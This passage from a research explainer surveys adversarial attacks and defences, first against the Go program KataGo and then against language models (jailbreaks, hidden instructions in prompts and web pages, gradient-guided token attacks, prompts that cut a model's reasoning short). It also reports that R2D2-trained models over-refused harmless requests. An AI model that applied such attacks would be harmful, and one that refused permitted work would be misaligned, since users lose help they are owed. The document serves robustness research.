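In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for 293 more GPU-days. It learned to make a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and, on his third attempt, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

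From the start of the retraining to May 2024, KataGo's training took about 18,400 GPU-days. Turning the original cyclic adversary into the one with the larger ring took about 1,450, or 8% of that. But more than 99% of KataGo's games in this period were ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of the computation went into the seeded games, the defence took only about 55 GPU-days, far less than the attack. An attacker therefore needs much less computation than it takes to train a top Go program, but these figures do not show that attacking takes less than defending.

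### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, the final network lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against, provided it used a moderate amount of search.

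A ninth adversary, trained against this final network for 1,005 GPU-days, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The nine defence rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attack rounds took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But the defender also needed the first eight adversaries. Including their training, the defence took about 4,400 GPU-days, and the last attack took 23% as much.

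This last adversary had learned from eight earlier rounds, an advantage an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two others without access to the intermediate networks. One started from the early checkpoint and used 1,401 GPU-days in total. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other continued from the original cyclic adversary for 211 GPU-days and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made the program much harder for an outsider to beat at 4,096 visits, since the undefended network had lost 97% of its games.

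It is hard to say how long that protection would last. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. Either of the outsiders' attacks might make a similar jump with more training, or might never improve.

All these adversaries still attacked rings, but in different places on the board, and some put a very large group inside the ring while others put a tiny one. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits got its victim to build the ring partly from "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that an opponent normally cannot separate. When the adversary threatened to split one of the joints, the victim defended it and lost the entire ring, which it could have saved by capturing any of several exposed stones. A person who can stop one of these attacks can stop nearly all of them, but the network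 had to learn each variation separately.

The retraining also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender, which was still far stronger than any human.

### A vision transformer instead of convolutions

All the programs known to be vulnerable used, or probably used, convolutional networks. Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. A transformer relates distant parts of the board directly, so it might not learn the same rule.

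Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 16 layers and 29 million parameters entirely through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits per move, the network had an estimated strength just below the highest rating any human has reached, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained version moved the ring towards the centre, made small groups inside it and left little open space on the board. Pelrine found this attack the easiest to copy by hand.

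To check whether this attack was specific to transformers, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with a similar procedure. The same adversary beat that network. The comparison slightly favoured the transformer, because the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original attack at a lower playing strength. Further training made both programs stronger and more vulnerable.

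Tests on smaller boards make it less likely that the transformer fails because its 16 layers are too few to follow a ring around a large board. If depth were the problem, the transformer should do much better on small boards, but the attack still worked at 13 × 13. On an 11 × 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position with a ring in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was also nearly right, at 6.5%. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

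Combining convolutional and attention layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a network that uses both. Tseng and colleagues report that it plays better and handles cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but remains vulnerable.

### What the failed defences establish

These experiments suggest an argument that the weakness has a more fundamental cause than the training examples or the architecture. The training covered the known failure, a new architecture replaced the suspected cause, and attackers still found new failures with little effort. Each of these premises needs qualification.

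None of the programs tested combined the two defences. The transformer learned from ordinary self-play, without any hand-made cyclic positions, and all the retrained networks were convolutional. A transformer with adversarial training might generalise better from one kind of ring to another.

The training covered many examples of the cyclic attack but not every form of it, and most of the new failures are variants of that attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by its researchers, Wu pointed out that the attack with the exposed stones and the attack on the transformer both target cyclic groups. Only the gift attack is clearly different, and more search largely stops it. There is therefore strong evidence that the networks generalise poorly within one class of positions, but weaker evidence that each repair exposes an unrelated fault.

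The compute needed for a successful attack depended on the defence. Successful attacks on the retrained networks took between 5% and 26% of the compute used to train the victim. For the transformer, the 409 GPU-days of new training alone were 73% of what the victim had used, and the adversary's full training took more than four times as much as the victim's. An attacker could have trained a copy of the transformer with less compute and won half the games. The attack still matters because the adversary won with 600 visits against the victim's 65,536 by exploiting a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

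None of these defences was sufficient with the computation spent on it. The experiments also show that a program can have the cyclic weakness without using convolutions. Architecture may still have an effect, since Tseng and colleagues tested only one main transformer design and gave it a small fraction of KataGo's training.

These results also do not show that more rounds of retraining would fail. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough attacks, because learning to beat any fixed adversary takes little computation. A defence round took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while an attack round took between 238 and 1,195. Faster ways to generate varied attacks would therefore allow many more rounds. The nine completed rounds do not clearly show whether retraining was converging, partly because Tseng and colleagues stopped several attacks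 early to save computation.

Having ruled out convolutions as the sole cause, the researchers suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents like itself may rarely encounter large rings under threat, and so never learn to judge them. This is plausible, but every program in their experiments learned mainly through self-play, so the results can't show whether the cause is self-play or a more general weakness of neural networks. A better test would keep the architecture fixed and train against a varied population of opponents, a method other researchers have used for the video game StarCraft.

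### KataGo since 2024

Results up to May 2024 are mixed on whether the weakness was narrowing. New adversaries won less often than the original had against the undefended network, and their total training was longer. *Beyond the Board* (2024) also reports that new attacks take more computation than the first one did. But the additional training needed to adapt an existing adversary fell from 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network to 1,098 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024. The second adaptation may have taken unusually long because of its slow training schedule, so these figures do not establish a trend.

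In 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes them as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results for cyclic attacks. The new networks could be more robust because they combine a transformer with KataGo's much longer training, but greater strength in ordinary play is weak evidence of that. Testing their robustness requires training a new adversary against them, with a stated amount of computation and at several levels of search.

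## Language models: size, adversarial training and the attacker's budget

An attacker of a language model isn't bound by rules as a Go player is, and without a final score, it can be unclear whether an attack has succeeded. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Attackers try to make it answer wrongly, follow instructions hidden in a document, or comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse (a jailbreak).

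Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient in small steps, as they can when adjusting the brightness of pixels. The number of possible changes is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt.

Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set for text either. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out that adversarial training requires knowing the permitted changes in advance. Developers therefore train against known attacks, but someone may later find a new one.

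The right answer can be a matter of judgement. In one test, OpenAI asked a model how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. An automatic grader counted the model's answer as help with misconduct, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. Human raters often disagree about such cases too.

### Larger models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which they revised in 2025, avoided most of these problems by turning language models into classifiers. They used two families:

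- Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens,
- Qwen2.5, a more capable family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

In six tasks, the models had to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and identify the longer of two words. The added text cannot change the right answer in the last two tasks, and the researchers checked this by hand on a sample from the others. A seventh task, for Qwen2.5 only, tested whether models refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

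Every attack added a few tokens to the prompt. One used random tokens, one searched for tokens without gradients, and the strongest searched with gradients. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones, so unlike attack-tested accuracy, it excludes inputs the model already got wrong.

Increasing model size alone improved robustness on only some tasks. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, except that larger models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Those models had already received safety training, so size was not the only influence.

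More computation for the attacker helped much more consistently. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation per input, the results roughly follow

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

where c and a depend on the model and the task. With a = 0.5, for illustration, four times the computation doubles the odds of success, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 50% to 67%. The curves are smooth, so there is no obvious budget below which an attack is hopeless. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though not on every task.

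### Training against one attack and testing with another

Howe and colleagues carried out adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn partly from the pool and partly from unaltered text. They made the attack stronger each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

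Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that smaller models reached the same level with fewer FLOPs. The best existing CIFAR-10 image classifier had also been too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Models that started with an advantage kept it during adversarial training but did not extend it.

How far the robustness carried over depended on the new attack.

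- Training against the gradient-guided search also protected models of every size against the weaker search without gradients.
- Training against random tokens gave little protection against the gradient-guided search. Its success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by less for large ones.
- If the attacker inserted the tokens shortly before the end of the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
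- If the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

In the last case, the attack changed only the position of the added text, much as the later attacks on KataGo changed only the shape or position of the ring. The result suggests that the resistance the models had learned depended partly on where the added text appeared, but the researchers ran this test only once because it took a lot of computation.

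### Paying once for defence and every time for attack

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models on the spam task, using 0.001% as much computation as pretraining, the original training on general text. An attack that used 0.0001% of the pretraining computation on each input succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards.

Pretraining takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so training on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per parameter. This gives the following budgets for the largest model.

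| Use | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Adversarial training, once | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Attack, per input | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |

One attack takes a tenth as much computation as the whole defence. An attacker who needs only one success, on any input, must attack two inputs on average before adversarial training and more than ten after it. The expected computation per success therefore rises from a fifth of the defender's total to more than all of it. The defender also trains the model only once, however many attackers there are. This makes adversarial training well worth the computation for a spam filter that faces thousands of attacks, but less so where one success is enough to cause serious harm.

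Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender adds adversarial training. Suppose the attacker's computation has to grow in proportion to the defender's raised to the power s. If s = 1, the success rate stays the same when both sides double their computation. In their experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so at any fixed size the attacker gains when both sides increase their computation by the same factor. With s = 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only ten times as much computation to match a hundred times the adversarial training. The balance is even worse for the defender if the attack differs from the one used in training.

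Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, because the attacker needed more computation for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. This is possible, but they are extrapolating from classifiers under one known attack, and somebody could find a more efficient one.

### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

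Adversarial training of language models takes a lot of computation, mainly because of the search for harmful token sequences. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) developed R2D2, a method that trains a model against such sequences. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example. PGD on an image usually takes ten of each.

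Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Embeddings can change gradually, so ten steps of a PGD-style attack are enough. Training then makes a safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely, even with the altered embeddings. One version took a total of about 550,000 passes, about 1/300 of the 166 million that R2D2 took.

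The altered embeddings do not correspond to actual words, and replacing a word may move its embedding much further than the training limit allows. The method therefore doesn't guarantee protection against real text, so that protection needs to be tested. On 40 harmful requests, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained this way and 40% of the time against one trained with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to altered embeddings and its resistance to altered text, but the published p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

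Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturbed the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. They attacked the model by pushing its activations at four layers towards a harmful answer, and trained it to refuse anyway. They tested Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and under six kinds of attack.

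| Training | MMLU | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| Plus training to refuse harmful requests | 63.9% | 14.3% |
| Plus perturbed embeddings and activations | 61.3% | 6.8% |

Plain refusal training brought most of the improvement, without lowering the MMLU score. Adding the perturbations halved the remaining attack success rate, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, or too low, because Sheshadri and colleagues later found jailbreaks by hand.

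A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, like the small digit network that gave the same answer for every image. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had moved some way towards refusing everything. It refused harmless commands, such as a request for a story, apparently because they had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in its training data. It answered requests phrased in a different style, whether harmless or harmful. Common tests of ability had missed the problem because they do not present questions in the chat format that users get.

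Researchers have since tried to combine the two approaches. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks on actual tokens to training on embeddings and takes about as long as training on embeddings alone. The paper also cites evidence that training against short added text can protect against much longer additions, with the protected length growing as the square of the length used in training.

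### More computation for each answer

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and developers can let them do so for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks tested.

In one group of tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and used it to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed attacker effort, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, instructions hidden on web pages also stopped working in most settings. In a few cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's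 more complicated instructions.

The results were less clear when 40 people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules. They did not know how much reasoning the model was using. At the lowest of five reasoning levels, they needed 11 attempts on average to find a prompt that worked. At the three middle levels they needed about 16, and at the highest almost 23. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, but only about 20% at the top three.

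The highest level doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. Zaremba and colleagues report several other exceptions.

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers found wordings for which an answer was not clearly a violation, and longer reasoning did not help.
- Some prompts made the model reason less, which weakened it. This worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning was often a bad sign. Among answers at the same requested level, attacks usually succeeded more often in the longest 5% than in those of median length, perhaps because the model was stuck in an unproductive loop.

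Longer reasoning also did little against altered images, lowering the attack success rate only from 46% to 39% on a version of o1 with vision, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They suspected that a model must already be fairly robust to benefit from extra computation. To test this, they took three related models that answer questions about images and told them to ignore any text in the picture. An attacker with access to the weights then altered the pixels to make the model repeat an insult from the picture. The numbers below are the attacker's loss after 300 steps, so higher is better for the defender.

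| Earlier adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. Each figure averages only two runs, but the difference in the last row is large. For attacks on images, computation at answering time therefore seems to help only when combined with adversarial training, and not to replace it.

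Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But if attackers can access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the model less robust.

### Newer models and later stages of training

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how many FLOPs it takes to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, this number rose 20-fold for a gradient-guided attack, but only 2.8-fold for a low-compute attack that uses ready-made prompts. After ten attempts, the low-compute attack had succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model and 94% against the large one.

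Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation, which leaves only a factor of about 1.4 to attribute to greater resistance. For the attack that needs less computation, the total also includes running a separate model that judges the answers. The judging model's computation does not grow with the target's size, so including it lowers the measured increase.

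More training did not always help either. Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, has a public version from each stage of its training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four versions, making up to ten attempts per request.

| Last stage of training | Gradient-guided attack | Attack by another model | Ready-made prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
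| Preferences between answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Training on example answers made the model much safer, but later stages with other goals, such as better mathematics, undid part of this. Developers who test only an early version may therefore overestimate the robustness of the final one. Training aimed at safety had mixed effects. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of attacks by another model from 98% to 75%, but raised the success rate of the gradient-guided attack from 36% to 67%.

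The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger commercial models of 2026. Low attack success rates in a developer's own tests deserve caution for those models too. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed attacks for 12 recent defences and overcame them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of these defences had found almost no failures but, as with image classifiers, had used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

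None of these evaluators claims to guarantee robustness. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their models can be broken, and Howe and colleagues warn that resisting today's best attacks does not ensure safety against attackers with more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend making attacks take more resources than they are worth instead of aiming for perfect robustness.

### What a certificate can cover

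Existing certificates for text cover only narrow sets of changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists methods that hide words at random, replace them with synonyms, or delete tokens. According to the paper, some older methods for changes to individual words are difficult to scale to large models.

Deleting tokens can provide such a guarantee. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and refuses if a detector flags the full text or any of the shortened versions. One of these texts is the original request, so if the detector recognises it as harmful, no addition of up to 20 tokens can get past the system.

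The check takes only 21 runs of the detector, but if the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, those runs could raise the rate of false alarms to as much as 21%. If the attacker can instead insert ten tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten to delete, so the system can try only a sample. The certificate also does not apply if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

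Randomized smoothing is harder to apply to a model that writes free text than to a classifier. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that write answers about images, but certifies robustness only to changes in the image. *CluCERT* (2025) proposes a faster form of smoothing for text and computes its certificate for a filtered version of the prompt.

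One pass through a language model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and image certificates commonly use 100,000 samples. With that many samples, certifying the classification of a single 300-token prompt by a model with 11.6 billion parameters would take roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. That is more than three times the computation for the entire adversarial training of the largest Pythia model in the spam example.
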